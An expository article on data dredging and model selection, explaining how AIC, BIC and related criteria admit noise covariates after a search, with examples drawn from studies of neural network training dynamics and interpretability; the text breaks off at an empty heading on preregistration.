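# Data dredging and model selection in the study of training dynamics and interpretability

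## What it means to search data for an explanation

Data dredging is the practice of searching many variables, models or analyses and reporting the best of them without accounting for the search. It is a failure of model selection, the ordinary practice of choosing one description of a data set from several candidates. Even when the selection rule is sound and the analyst is honest, the chosen candidate can still explain nothing, because among enough candidates some fit by chance. Statisticians know the problem from ecology, medicine and economics. It also affects machine learning research on training dynamics (how neural networks change while they learn) and interpretability (what happens inside them). In both fields, measurements are easy to make, and a single network can yield thousands of candidate explanations.

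### Forty runs and twenty metrics

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the outputs fit a set of examples. One training process from start to finish is called a run, and the copies of the network that researchers save during a run are called checkpoints. Each run has a seed, a number that determines its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can take very different amounts of time to reach the same accuracy, and researchers would like to know why.

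Suppose an analyst has 40 such runs and wants to explain convergence time, the number of training steps before accuracy on held-back examples first passes a fixed threshold. For each run the analyst also has 20 metrics, such as the size of the weights early in training and their spread in the last layer. Unknown to the analyst, a random-number generator produced all the metric values, so no metric has any real relationship to convergence time or to any other metric. The analyst correlates each metric with convergence time, keeps the one with the strongest correlation, and writes a paragraph on why large early weights slow a network down. The analyst chose this metric because it fitted the data, then used the same fit as evidence for the explanation.

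Real studies can look similar on the surface. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a small network 40 times, with 40 seeds, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some runs converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers tracked 14 metrics of the weights through training, including norms, means and variances. Their metrics come from actual networks, and their analysis is much more elaborate than picking the metric that best matches the outcome. But they also had a few dozen runs, a list of things to measure, and an outcome to explain.

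### What a good fit is worth

A covariate, or predictor, is a measured variable proposed as an explanation of an outcome. In the example, each metric is a covariate, and the simplest model that uses one is a straight line, in which convergence time equals a constant, plus a slope times the metric, plus an error. The usual summary of fit is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for in the data used to fit it. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of the outcome's squared deviations from its mean.

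Even a useless covariate has an R² above zero, because in a finite sample chance alone gives the fitted line some slope. With 40 runs and normally distributed noise, a single noise metric has an average R² of 1/39, or about 0.026, which is too small to report. But the analyst keeps the best of 20 such metrics, and that one typically has an R² of about 0.113, or a correlation of 0.34. On a scatter plot, this looks like a modest real effect.

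The p-value does not rescue the analyst. It is the probability, if the covariate had no relation to the outcome, of an association at least as strong as the one in the data, and by convention many fields count a result as statistically significant when it falls below 0.05. For an R² of 0.113 in 40 runs the p-value is about 0.034. That figure answers a question about one metric, named in advance. The analyst's actual procedure was to look at 20 and keep the best, and the probability that the best of 20 noise metrics does at least this well is one half. (The probability that at least one of the 20 falls below 0.05 is 64 percent.)

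The analyst can also combine metrics. A model with all 20 noise metrics has an average R² of 20/39, so it seems to explain about half of the variation in convergence time, and with 39 such metrics the fit to 40 runs would be perfect. This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one sample that will not recur in the next. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, demonstrate it with artificial time series in which each value depends on the previous three. They fitted models that used from one to fifteen previous values. Error on the data used for fitting fell with every value added, but error on new data was lowest at three. When each value instead depended on the previous ten, and the series had only 100 or 500 points, even the true model was not the best predictor, because estimating so many parameters from so little data reduced accuracy more than the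 extra terms improved it.

### AIC and BIC

An analyst therefore cannot use fit alone to choose between models of different sizes. The general measure of fit here is the likelihood, the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the parameter values that maximize it. Adding a covariate can raise this maximum but never lower it. As a result, an analyst who chooses by maximum likelihood will invariably choose the largest model available, as Schwarz (1978) observed in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*.

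Information criteria add a penalty for size. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the maximised likelihood, k the number of estimated parameters and n the number of observations. A lower AIC is better, and AIC values are meaningful only when compared between models of the same data. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023) illustrate the penalty with a simulation in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*. They generated 150 observations of an outcome that depended on one covariate and was unrelated to a second. Adding the second covariate to the model improved the log-likelihood from −368.05 to −367.97. This lowered −2 ln L by 0.16, but the extra parameter added 2 to the penalty, so the smaller model had the lower AIC by less than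 2 points. By the usual rules of thumb, a gap that small leaves the larger model some support, even though its second covariate is useless.

The two formulas serve different purposes, despite their similar form. AIC is for prediction. A model's error on the data used to fit it understates its error on new data. As Ding and colleagues describe it, Akaike's idea was to approximate the error on new data by adding a correction to the error on the fitted data. When error is measured by the log-likelihood, the correction is the number of parameters, and the factor of 2 only changes the scale.

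BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over all its possible parameter values and weighted by their prior plausibility. Large models tend to do badly on this average because most of their parameter values fit poorly. As n grows, the values that fit well shrink into a small region around the best fit, with a width proportional to 1/√n in each direction. With k parameters, the volume of that region is proportional to n to the power −k/2, and −2 times the logarithm of that gives k ln n, the BIC penalty. Schwarz proved that the terms other than the fit and this penalty, including the prior, stay bounded as n grows, so they drop out of the comparison in large samples. His proof assumes independent observations, so it applies to 40 separate runs but not to a hundred checkpoints from one run.

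BIC penalizes complexity more heavily than AIC once there are eight or more observations. It is also consistent, meaning that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the probability that BIC picks it approaches one as the data accumulate. AIC is not consistent, but it does well at prediction when the truth is more complicated than any candidate. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) quotes Sober's remark that people almost always treat the two as competitors even though they "provide estimates of different things". *Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (2015) tentatively suggests that analysts use each rule only for the purpose for which its inventor introduced it. In practice, analysts use the rules more loosely. Hu and colleagues, for example, used BIC to decide how many distinct states of training their model should have, because a stronger preference for simple models gives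 more interpretable ones. This is a sensible reason, but it differs from BIC's original purpose, which was to approximate the marginal likelihood.

For a straight-line model with normal errors, adding covariates to an empty model (one with only a constant) changes −2 ln L by n ln(1 − R²). In the 40 runs, adding all 20 noise metrics typically improves the fit by about 29 points. The penalty is 40 points under AIC and about 74 under BIC, so both criteria correctly reject the model. The best single metric improves the fit by about 4.8 points, and the penalty is 2 under AIC and 3.7 under BIC, so both accept it. The penalties increase with the number of parameters but don't account for the search among 20 metrics.

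The formulas for AIC and BIC contain the likelihood, the number of parameters and, for BIC, the number of observations, but not the number of models the analyst tried. A one-metric model has three parameters (constant, slope and error variance) whether the analyst chose the metric in advance or found it by searching through 20 or 20,000. AIC is a fair estimate of predictive loss for a model fixed beforehand, although even then selection by AIC admits a single useless covariate more often than a test at the conventional 5 percent level. But the lowest of 21 such estimates, one for each of 20 metrics and one for the model with no metric, may be low because the model is good or because the estimate's error happened to be favourable. Allowing combinations of the 20 metrics raises the number of possible models to 1,048,576 without changing either formula.

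A Bayesian can account for the search in the prior by giving each model a smaller prior probability as the number of candidates grows. But choosing by BIC alone amounts, in large samples, to giving every candidate the same prior probability. With 20 one-metric models and one model with no metrics, that means starting from odds of 20 to 1 that some metric matters, which few analysts would defend.

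### Exploring and testing

Searching data for an explanation is still legitimate. Earlier studies had found that the L2 norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, predicts grokking, the sudden and late step from memorising the training examples to handling new ones. Hu and colleagues found in their search that the same metric separated fast runs from slow ones on the addition task. They present their automated approach as a complement to earlier work in which researchers found useful metrics by hand. Automation even has an advantage, because researchers who search by hand usually leave no count of what they looked at and dropped.

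Open exploration and dredging differ in what the analyst claims at the end. In open exploration, the analyst reports the search as well as the result, stating that 20 metrics were compared against one outcome and that early weight size came first, with an R² of 0.113. This result is a hypothesis, and the next step is to train new runs and look at that metric alone. In dredging, the analyst writes that the study tested whether early weight size predicts convergence time, and that it does, with p = 0.034. Both reports use the same data and arithmetic, but a reader of the second will think chance had about a one-in-thirty probability of producing such a result, when the search made that probability about one in two. Psychologists call a common form of this HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known. It does not require bad faith, because an analyst who plots all 20 metrics, notices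 a trend in one and then runs a single test will remember running only that test.

The harm a false winner does depends on how it is used. Ding and colleagues distinguish selecting a model for prediction from selecting one for inference, meaning insight into how the data came about. A model that is merely the "lucky winner" among close competitors may still predict about as well as any of them, but interpreting it can mislead badly. In the running example, the winner would forecast new runs with a squared error roughly a tenth larger than that of the plain average. That is a minor problem for prediction, but the winner is false as an explanation of why some networks learn slowly.

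### Where the candidates come from

Interpretability adds other kinds of candidates. A network processes an input in successive stages, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use it.

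A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often many thousands. Each direction is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of a particular city, and they often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

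A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections (called edges) that researchers think produces a given behaviour. They typically find one by disabling or replacing parts of the network and checking whether the behaviour persists.

| Kind of study | What needs explaining | What the analyst can choose among |
|---|---|---|
| Training dynamics | Convergence time, or a sudden jump in accuracy | Metrics, checkpoints at which to read them, thresholds |
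| Probing | Where a network encodes a property | Layers, positions in the text, checkpoints, types of probe |
| SAE features | Which feature matches a concept | Features, layers, autoencoders of different sizes |
| Circuits | Which parts produce a behaviour | Components, edges, test prompts, ways of disabling a part |

These choices multiply. A probing study with 12 layers, 5 text positions and 4 checkpoints has 240 candidates before anyone varies the probe. If an autoencoder supplies 16,000 features, all unrelated to a concept, about 800 will pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. For the same reason, a brain scan of a dead salmon once appeared to show activity. The number of candidate circuits is far larger, at least on paper. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), which alone form more than 10⁴³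 subsets.

Settings are easier to overlook because they do not look like hypotheses. Hu and colleagues had to choose the accuracy that counts as convergence. They used 0.9 for the addition task, 0.97 for recognising handwritten digits and 0.4 for a deliberately destabilised image classifier, each slightly below the highest accuracy on the task. This rule is reasonable and they state it openly, but another analyst could defend a different threshold. In the running example, each new threshold gives 40 new convergence times and 20 more comparisons. Ten thresholds give 200 comparisons, but these amount to fewer than 200 independent candidates because convergence times at neighbouring thresholds resemble each other. The number is still more than 20, and how much more depends on how closely the ten versions of the outcome agree.

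## How information criteria let noise into a model

An information criterion accepts an extra covariate if the improvement in fit is larger than the penalty for one more parameter. Let λ be twice the gain in log-likelihood:

λ = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀)

Here L₀ is the maximised likelihood of the smaller model and L₁ that of the model with the extra covariate. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives:

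AIC₁ − AIC₀ = 2 − λ

BIC₁ − BIC₀ = ln n − λ

The larger model has the lower AIC when λ exceeds 2 and the lower BIC when λ exceeds ln n, which is 3.69 for 40 runs.

### The bar for one covariate

If the covariate is noise, then in large samples λ follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. AIC adds the covariate when λ exceeds 2, meaning the normal variable is more than √2, or 1.414, from zero. This has probability 0.157, so using AIC to decide on one extra covariate is in effect a significance test with a cut-off of 0.157 instead of the usual 0.05. With 40 runs, BIC requires λ to exceed ln 40, or 3.69. The normal variable must then be more than 1.92 from zero, which has probability 0.055. BIC is close to the conventional test here only because of the sample size, since ln n crosses the 5 percent point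 at 47 observations. With 40 runs and normal errors, both probabilities are slightly higher than these large-sample values, at about 0.171 and 0.063.

The thresholds can also be stated as correlations, because λ equals −n ln(1 − R²) when the smaller model has only a constant. With 40 runs, adding a metric lowers AIC if its correlation with convergence time is stronger than 0.22, and lowers BIC if it is stronger than 0.30.

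The penalty of 2 comes from a calculation about prediction, and the error rate of 0.157 is a by-product. A noise covariate lowers −2 ln L by 1 on average on the data used to fit it, because the average of a squared standard normal variable is 1. On new data, the fitted slope is only error and raises −2 ln L by about 1 on average. The larger model's advantage on the original data is therefore too large by about 2 on average, and the penalty subtracts this excess. This corrects only the average, and λ can be far from 1 in any single data set.

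Sutherland and colleagues checked how often this matters by repeating their simulation, with one real covariate and one useless one, on 1,000 data sets of 150 observations. The model with both covariates had a lower AIC than the true model in 12.8 percent of the data sets. When they compared a model with only the useless covariate to a model with only a constant, the useless covariate won in 13.8 percent. Both figures are below the theoretical 15.7 percent. With 1,000 data sets the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so 13.8 is within ordinary variation, while 12.8 is lower than chance would usually make it. Both comparisons use the same data sets, so they are not two independent checks of the theory. Either way, the error rate is more than twice the conventional 5 percent. (Their text gives the condition for the larger model to win as an AIC difference below 2, but by their own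 formula it should be below 0.)

Real data rarely show whether a covariate that meets this threshold is noise. Sutherland and colleagues reanalysed a textbook example that predicts which households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would switch to a safer well nearby, given the arsenic level and the distance. Adding an interaction, which lets the effect of distance depend on the arsenic level, raised the log-likelihood from −1965.33 to −1963.81. That makes λ about 3.04 and the p-value about 0.08. The interaction is therefore not significant at the 5 percent level, but it improves the AIC by about one point. It would worsen the BIC in any survey of more than 20 households, because ln 21 is above 3.04. As the researchers point out, the interaction may still be real, and only more data could show whether it is.

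### Twenty candidates

The analyst with 40 training runs has 20 independent noise metrics to try. Each fails the AIC bar with probability 0.843 (1 − 0.157), so all 20 fail with probability 0.843²⁰, or about 0.033. At least one therefore passes in about 97 percent of such studies. Under BIC, at least one passes in about 68 percent (1 − 0.945²⁰). When each metric is tested alone, an average of about three of the 20 pass under AIC and about one under BIC.

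A stricter margin still often admits noise metrics. If the analyst accepts a metric only when it lowers AIC by at least 2 points, λ must reach 4. A single noise metric reaches that threshold with probability 0.046, and at least one of 20 reaches it in about 61 percent of studies.

Similar arithmetic gives the size of the typical winner. The best of 20 noise metrics stays below a given level half the time if each metric stays below it with probability 0.5^(1/20), or 0.966. A single noise metric therefore exceeds that level with probability 0.034. With 40 runs, the level is a correlation of 0.34, which is above both bars.

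Once the model has a constant, the 40 convergence times can vary in 39 independent directions. A noise metric has no tendency to line up with any of them, so on average it explains 1/39 of the variance. Each further noise metric explains another 1/39 on average, so the model with all 20 has an expected R² of 20/39, about 0.51.

AIC's penalty is too small when a metric is selected as the best of many. A pure-noise metric chosen in advance gains 1 point on average in the original data and loses about 1 on new data, so a penalty of 2 is right. The best of 20 such metrics typically gains 4.8 points in the original data and loses about 5 on new data, because its slope is also pure error. The correct penalty would be about 10 points, but AIC subtracts only 2.

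The gap widens as the search grows. Among 1,000 noise covariates, the largest λ is typically about 11.5. The simulation by Sutherland and colleagues illustrates this, since 1,000 data sets with one useless covariate each are much like one search through 1,000 useless covariates. In their most extreme data set, the useless covariate lowered AIC by 10.53 points compared with the constant-only model (λ = 12.53). An analyst who saw only that data set would have thought the evidence for the covariate overwhelming.

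### Freedman's paradox

In *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983), the statistician David Freedman showed that a model of pure noise can look convincing when an analyst fits it in two rounds. He generated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 covariates, all independent normal noise. He first fitted a model with all 50 covariates, then discarded those with a p-value above 0.25 and fitted the rest to the same 100 observations. Covariates with no relation to the outcome passed tests of significance both individually and as a group, a result statisticians call Freedman's paradox.

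Freedman ran the simulation 10 times. A statistics blogger, Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times and averaged the results:

| | First round, all 50 covariates | Second round, survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole model | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F statistic is the variance a model explains per covariate, divided by the variance left over per remaining degree of freedom. For noise it should be close to 1, as it is in the first round. In the second round F triples, and the average p-value falls well below 0.05. R² goes down, however, so an analyst who looked only at R² might think the screening was a sensible precaution.

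About a quarter of the covariates, 12 or 13, survive the screening. These have the strongest chance associations and account for most of the fit. For a standard normal variable, the most extreme quarter of the values contributes about 72 percent of the sum of squares. If the covariates were exactly uncorrelated in the sample, the second model would therefore keep about 72 percent of the first model's R² of 0.50, or 0.36. The simulated average is a little lower, at 0.31, because covariates generated independently still correlate slightly in a finite sample, so their slopes change when the analyst removes the others. The F-test assumes that the analyst chose the surviving covariates in advance. Twelve or thirteen noise covariates chosen in advance would have an average R² of only about 0.125, so an R² of 0.31 appears significant.

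Freedman also calculated that if the number of covariates k and the number of observations n grow together, with k/n fixed at ρ, the first-round R² approaches ρ, F approaches 1, and the number of covariates that pass a test at level α approaches αk. More data therefore don't lower R² if the analyst keeps adding covariates at the same rate. The running example, with 20 metrics and 40 runs, has the same ratio as Freedman's simulation. If the analyst trained 400 networks and measured 200 noise metrics on each, the full model would still account for about half the variance, and about 31 metrics would pass the AIC threshold instead of three.

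*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) quotes Freedman's conclusion that when there are many unrelated variables and no clear prior specification, uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

Rencher and Pun studied the same inflation three years before Freedman. *Inflation of R² in Best Subset Regression* (1980) reported that selecting a subset of covariates can double the expected R² compared with no selection. The inflation is larger in the running example, where the best of 20 metrics typically has more than four times the average R² of a metric chosen in advance.

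The University of Wisconsin's *Example* (2015) turns their idea into a classroom exercise with 100 observations and 50 noise covariates. The full model had an R² of 46.2 percent and an F of 0.84, so the F-test was correctly not significant. Stepwise regression then added or removed one covariate at a time according to its t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error). With a cut-off of 2, it kept two covariates, with an R² of 9.5 percent and an F of 5.09 (a p-value of about 0.008). With a cut-off of 1.645, it kept six, with an R² of 22.9 percent and an F of 4.61.

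On the same scale, the AIC threshold is a t-statistic of about 1.41, and the BIC threshold for 100 observations is about 2.15. The first cut-off in the exercise was therefore only slightly more lenient than BIC. The exercise used one data set, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

*Data snooping*, a set of Stanford course notes, reports a simulation of forward selection with AIC on 100 data sets, each with 100 observations and 40 noise covariates. Forward selection starts from a constant and adds the most helpful covariate at each step until AIC stops falling. Half of the selected covariates had p-values below 0.05 in the final model. AIC's p-value threshold of 0.157 cannot alone explain a share this large. If selection only removed covariates with p-values above 0.157, the remaining p-values would be spread evenly from 0 to 0.157, and only about 32 percent would be below 0.05.

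The excess probably arises because each accepted noise covariate makes the next one easier to accept. It absorbs some of the outcome's scatter, so the remaining scatter looks smaller than it really is, and a chance association looks stronger against it. In the running example, the first metric must account for 4.9 percent of the variance in convergence time to lower AIC. Once a selected metric with an R² of 0.113 is in the model, the next must account for 4.9 percent of the remaining variance, which is 4.3 percent of the original variance. The required share of the original variance falls further with each noise metric added.

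Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) studied this effect in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*. (This is L. S. Freedman, not the David Freedman of the paradox.) They concluded that the true error rate can be very different from the nominal one, and that this becomes a practical concern when there are more than 0.25 variables per observation. The Stanford simulation has 0.4, and the 40 runs with 20 metrics have 0.5.

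### Heavier penalties

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. For small samples, many analysts replace AIC with a corrected version, AICc:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

AICc corrects AIC's tendency to select models that are too large when there are few observations per parameter. With 40 runs, the correction is 0.32 for a model with only a constant (k = 2, counting the error variance) and 0.67 for a model with one metric (k = 3), so the first metric adds 2.34 points to the penalty instead of 2. Later metrics add more. The ninth adds 3.8 points, which is more than it would add under BIC, and the twentieth adds about 10. AICc therefore protects well against a model with many noise metrics, but it barely increases the penalty for the first one.

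BIC starts with a higher bar, which rises with the number of observations. The probability that at least one of 20 noise metrics passes is about 68 percent with 40 runs and about 16 percent with 1,000, and it falls below 5 percent at about 9,000. This improvement depends on the list of metrics staying the same length. With 9,000 observations and 16,000 noise features, about 40 features would pass.

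The penalty can also depend on the number of candidates. Foster and George, in *The Risk Inflation Criterion for Multiple Regression*, proposed a penalty of 2 ln p per covariate, where p is the number of covariates available. They judged selection rules by the most that prediction error can increase when the analyst has to select the covariates instead of knowing the correct ones. When the covariates are uncorrelated, their rule does substantially better on this measure than AIC or BIC and is close to the best possible. The penalty grows with p at roughly the same rate as the largest λ among p noise covariates. For 20 metrics it is 5.99, above the 4.8 points that the best noise metric typically gains.

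| Rule | λ needed for the first metric | Probability that one noise metric passes | Probability that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 0.157 | 97% |
| AICc, 40 runs | 2.34 | 0.126 | 93% |
| BIC, 40 runs | 3.69 | 0.055 | 68% |
| 2 ln p, 20 metrics | 5.99 | 0.014 | 25% |

The probabilities in the table are large-sample approximations. Exact values for 40 runs with normal errors are a little higher, and the last column becomes 98, 95, 73 and 30 percent.

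None of these penalties removes the problem entirely, and a larger penalty also excludes more real but weak effects. Foster and George's penalty is also difficult to use in practice because the analyst must know p. If the analyst plotted 60 metrics, dropped 40 that looked unpromising and set p to 20, the penalty would be 5.99 when it should be 8.19.

Lukacs and colleagues studied the same design as the running example, with 40 observations, 20 noise covariates and all 1,048,576 possible models. They used AICc, but they warn that ranking the models by AICc and keeping only the best would give results similar to those of stepwise selection. In their comparison, stepwise selection with a cut-off of 0.15 often selected useless covariates, and most of its confidence intervals for them missed the true slope of zero. They attribute the problem to choosing one best model from a small sample and drawing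 conclusions only from that model, whatever the selection method.

They recommend model averaging, which keeps all the models and weights each in proportion to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its AICc and the lowest AICc in the set. The slope of a covariate is then a weighted average over all models, counted as zero in models that leave the covariate out. Using plain AIC for simplicity, the winning metric in the running example typically scores 2.8 points better than the constant-only model, so it gets about four times the weight. This advantage is modest, and the other 19 one-metric models also take a share, so the analyst no longer has a single metric to write about. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, points out that several models may all look reasonable yet lead to different conclusions, a difficulty with choosing one model that averaging also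 addresses.

### The case for AIC

Much of this criticism holds AIC to a standard it was not designed to meet. Sutherland and colleagues stress that AIC is for predictive inferences and not necessarily for causal claims. A penalty of 2 is well justified for prediction. Let δ be the square of a covariate's true slope divided by the square of the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the covariate out causes a prediction error proportional to δ, while including it causes an error from estimating the slope, which is 1 on the same scale. Including it therefore improves prediction whenever δ is above 1. The average value of λ is 1 + δ, which is above 2 exactly when δ is above 1. An analyst who requires covariates to pass a 5 percent test will leave out weak ones that would have improved the forecasts.

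Sutherland and colleagues give an example using a single simulated data set with 200 observations and six covariates, whose true slopes were 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.1, 0 and 0. AIC selection kept the first four and dropped the two useless ones. The third and fourth had p-values of 0.067 and 0.154, so a 5 percent test would have dropped two real effects. However, the fourth only narrowly met the AIC criterion. With other random draws, AIC would sometimes have dropped it or kept one of the useless covariates.

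A useless covariate also does little harm if the analyst chose it in advance. With 40 runs, it raises the expected squared prediction error by about 2.5 percent, whereas the best of 20 noise metrics raises it by roughly 10 percent. This defence applies only when the model is used for forecasting.

Users of AIC also object to the setup of these simulations. Lukacs and colleagues describe their own example, in which no covariate matters, as an extreme case. They expect a real study to include at least a few covariates related to the outcome. They don't advocate fitting all possible models, and instead advise using theory and earlier research to choose a small set of plausible models before analysing the data.

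This is good advice, but more because of the theory than because the list is shorter. If the analyst cut the list from 20 metrics to four and all four were noise, at least one would still pass the AIC bar in about half of all studies, and the BIC bar in about 20 percent. A short list helps mainly when there are good reasons to expect its metrics to matter, because a metric that passes is then more likely to be real. Such a list is also hard to keep fixed in research on training. Once the checkpoints are saved, computing a fifth metric takes little effort, and an analyst whose first four have failed has a strong incentive to try it.

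## Estimates and p-values after selection, and how new data correct them

An analyst who keeps the best of 20 noise metrics usually reports a slope, a p-value and a confidence interval for it. Selection distorts all three, making the effect look larger and more certain than it is.

### Why selected effects look too large

An estimate from a finite sample equals the true effect plus an error. If analysts report an effect only when its estimate exceeds a threshold, readers mostly see samples in which the error made the estimate larger. Statisticians use the term selection bias for this overestimation. It affects real effects as well as noise, and it is largest for weak effects because they can pass the threshold only when the error is large.

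Lukacs and colleagues measured the bias with 1,000 simulated data sets of 40 observations each. One covariate had a true slope of 0.05, and seven others were noise. When stepwise selection with a p-value cut-off of 0.15 kept the real covariate, its estimated slope averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 40 observations, the standard error of the slope is about 0.16, so an estimate must be at least 0.235 from zero to pass. Every estimate that passes is more than four times the size of the true slope, and the average size is about 0.31. About 23 percent of these estimates have the wrong sign, so the average with signs kept is only about 0.17. The average of 0.168 therefore understates how far off a typical selected estimate is.

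### Intervals that miss the truth

If the analyst fixed the analysis in advance, 95 percent confidence intervals cover the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. In the running example, the usual interval around the winner's correlation of 0.34 is about 0.03 to 0.59, although the true correlation is zero. The winner's interval excludes zero in the 64 percent of studies where at least one metric has a p-value below 0.05, so it covers the true value in only 36 percent of studies.

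Selection does less damage when there are fewer options or when the selection rule rarely changes the answer. In one scenario in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014), ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals computed after selection still had a minimum coverage of about 91 percent.

The main simulation by Lukacs and colleagues has the same design as the running example, with 40 observations and 20 noise covariates. They averaged the slopes over all possible models in each of 1,000 data sets and, for comparison, ran stepwise selection on 10,000 data sets. The table gives these results and those for the weak covariate.

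| | Stepwise selection | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals for noise covariates | 41.9% | about 96% |
| Average estimate of a true slope of 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.031 |
| Bias divided by standard error | 0.645 | 0.119 |

A 95 percent interval includes zero only when the p-value is above 0.05, so if the p-values of the selected covariates had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.15, two thirds of the stepwise intervals would have covered zero. Coverage was lower because each accepted noise covariate makes the others look more precise. The researchers point out that with a cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.15, coverage would be zero, because every selected covariate would have a p-value below 0.05.

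The researchers claim that picking the single model with the lowest AICc would do about as badly. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible. In the simulation in the Stanford course notes, where AIC chose the model, half of the 95 percent intervals for the selected covariates excluded zero.

Model averaging has less of an advantage over stepwise selection than the table suggests, because the stepwise figures describe only covariates that survived selection, while the averaging figures describe every covariate in every data set. By the rough calculation above, the weak covariate survives in about one data set in six. If a stepwise analyst recorded a slope of zero in the others, its average slope across all data sets would be about 0.03, almost the same as with model averaging. The model-averaged estimate is also biased towards zero.

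Averaging also does not prevent dredging if an analyst searches the averaged results and reports only a covariate whose interval excludes zero. Each of the 20 averaged intervals excluded zero in about 4 percent of the data sets. If these exclusions were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero in about 57 percent of data sets.

### What an averaged slope means

A slope measures how the outcome changes with one covariate while the other covariates in the model stay constant. Its meaning therefore depends on the other covariates, and Lukacs and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about averaging slopes across models. They reply that their covariates are uncorrelated, so a slope is the same in every model. This is true of the process that generated the data, but in a sample of 40, independent covariates still have chance correlations of around 0.16. Real training metrics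 can be much more strongly correlated. For example, the size of the weights at step 1,000 is likely to be close to their size at step 2,000.

Suppose two metrics, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. Convergence time rises by one unit for each unit increase in the first metric and falls by one unit for each unit increase in the second, when the other stays constant. In a model with both metrics, the slope of the first is 1. In a model with only the first, the slope also includes part of the second metric's effect and is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If the two models have equal weight, the average slope is 0.55, which is not the slope in either model. Averaged predictions avoid this problem because every model predicts convergence time, so averaging is easier to defend for forecasts than for explanations.

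### Splitting the runs or correcting for the search

Another remedy is to choose a metric on one part of the data and test it on the rest. A metric that scored best by chance in the first part has no advantage in the second, so the ordinary p-value is valid there. The Stanford course notes apply this method to their noise simulation, selecting covariates by AIC on 60 of the 100 observations and testing the first selected covariate on the other 40. Only 4 percent of these p-values were below 0.05, compared with half without the split.

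In the running example, the analyst could choose a metric on 20 runs and test it on the other 20. With so few runs, the best of 20 noise metrics typically has a correlation of about 0.47, which looks even stronger than 0.34. But on the other 20 runs, that metric passes a 5 percent test only 5 percent of the time. The analyst must keep all checkpoints from a run in the same half, because they are not independent.

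Splitting the data reduces statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose one of the 20 metrics has a true correlation of 0.5 with convergence time. It has about a 55 percent chance of ranking first in the selection half and, if it does, about a 64 percent chance of passing the test in the other half. The analyst therefore finds it about 35 percent of the time.

The analyst could instead test all 20 metrics on all 40 runs and require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5 percent. The table compares the approaches, using approximations for normally distributed data.

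| Procedure | Total runs | Probability of finding the real metric |
|---|---|---|
| Name the metric in advance and test it | 40 | 92% |
| Test all 20 with a Bonferroni correction | 40 | 62% |
| Choose on 20 runs, test on 20 | 40 | 35% |
| Choose on 40 runs, test on 40 new ones | 80 | 80% |
| Test all 20 with a Bonferroni correction | 80 | 96% |

For a short, fixed list of metrics, correction is clearly more powerful than splitting. Splitting is more useful when nobody can list the candidates, perhaps because the analyst tried several convergence thresholds and dropped odd-looking runs along the way. Bonferroni's method divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates, so it can't be used when that number is unknown, but a split doesn't require it. A different random split may produce a different winner, and an analyst who tries several splits and reports the best is again selecting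 among results.

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, proposed intervals that remain valid under any selection rule. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors, with K large enough that the intervals for every slope in every candidate model are simultaneously correct with 95 percent probability. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) explains that K has no general formula, so analysts approximate it by simulation. The extra width is hard to avoid because valid inference after selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference, as *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows.

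For 20 uncorrelated metrics in a large sample, K is about 3.0 instead of 1.96, so the intervals are about 54 percent wider. With correlated metrics, K can be larger, up to about 5.6. In the scenario from *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* where ordinary intervals had a minimal coverage of 91 percent, the wider intervals had a minimal coverage of about 96 percent. The wider intervals cover the slope in the selected model, so the meaning of that slope still depends on which other metrics are in the model.

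Conditional selective inference is a narrower correction that compares the winning metric's p-value only with those from data sets in which the same metric would have won. The lowest p-value among 20 independent noise metrics is u or lower with probability 1 − (1 − u)²⁰, so a reported p-value of 0.034 becomes 0.50. The correction requires a selection rule that someone can write down or repeat, which an analyst who looked at plots and followed a hunch does not have.

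### Preregistration and new runs

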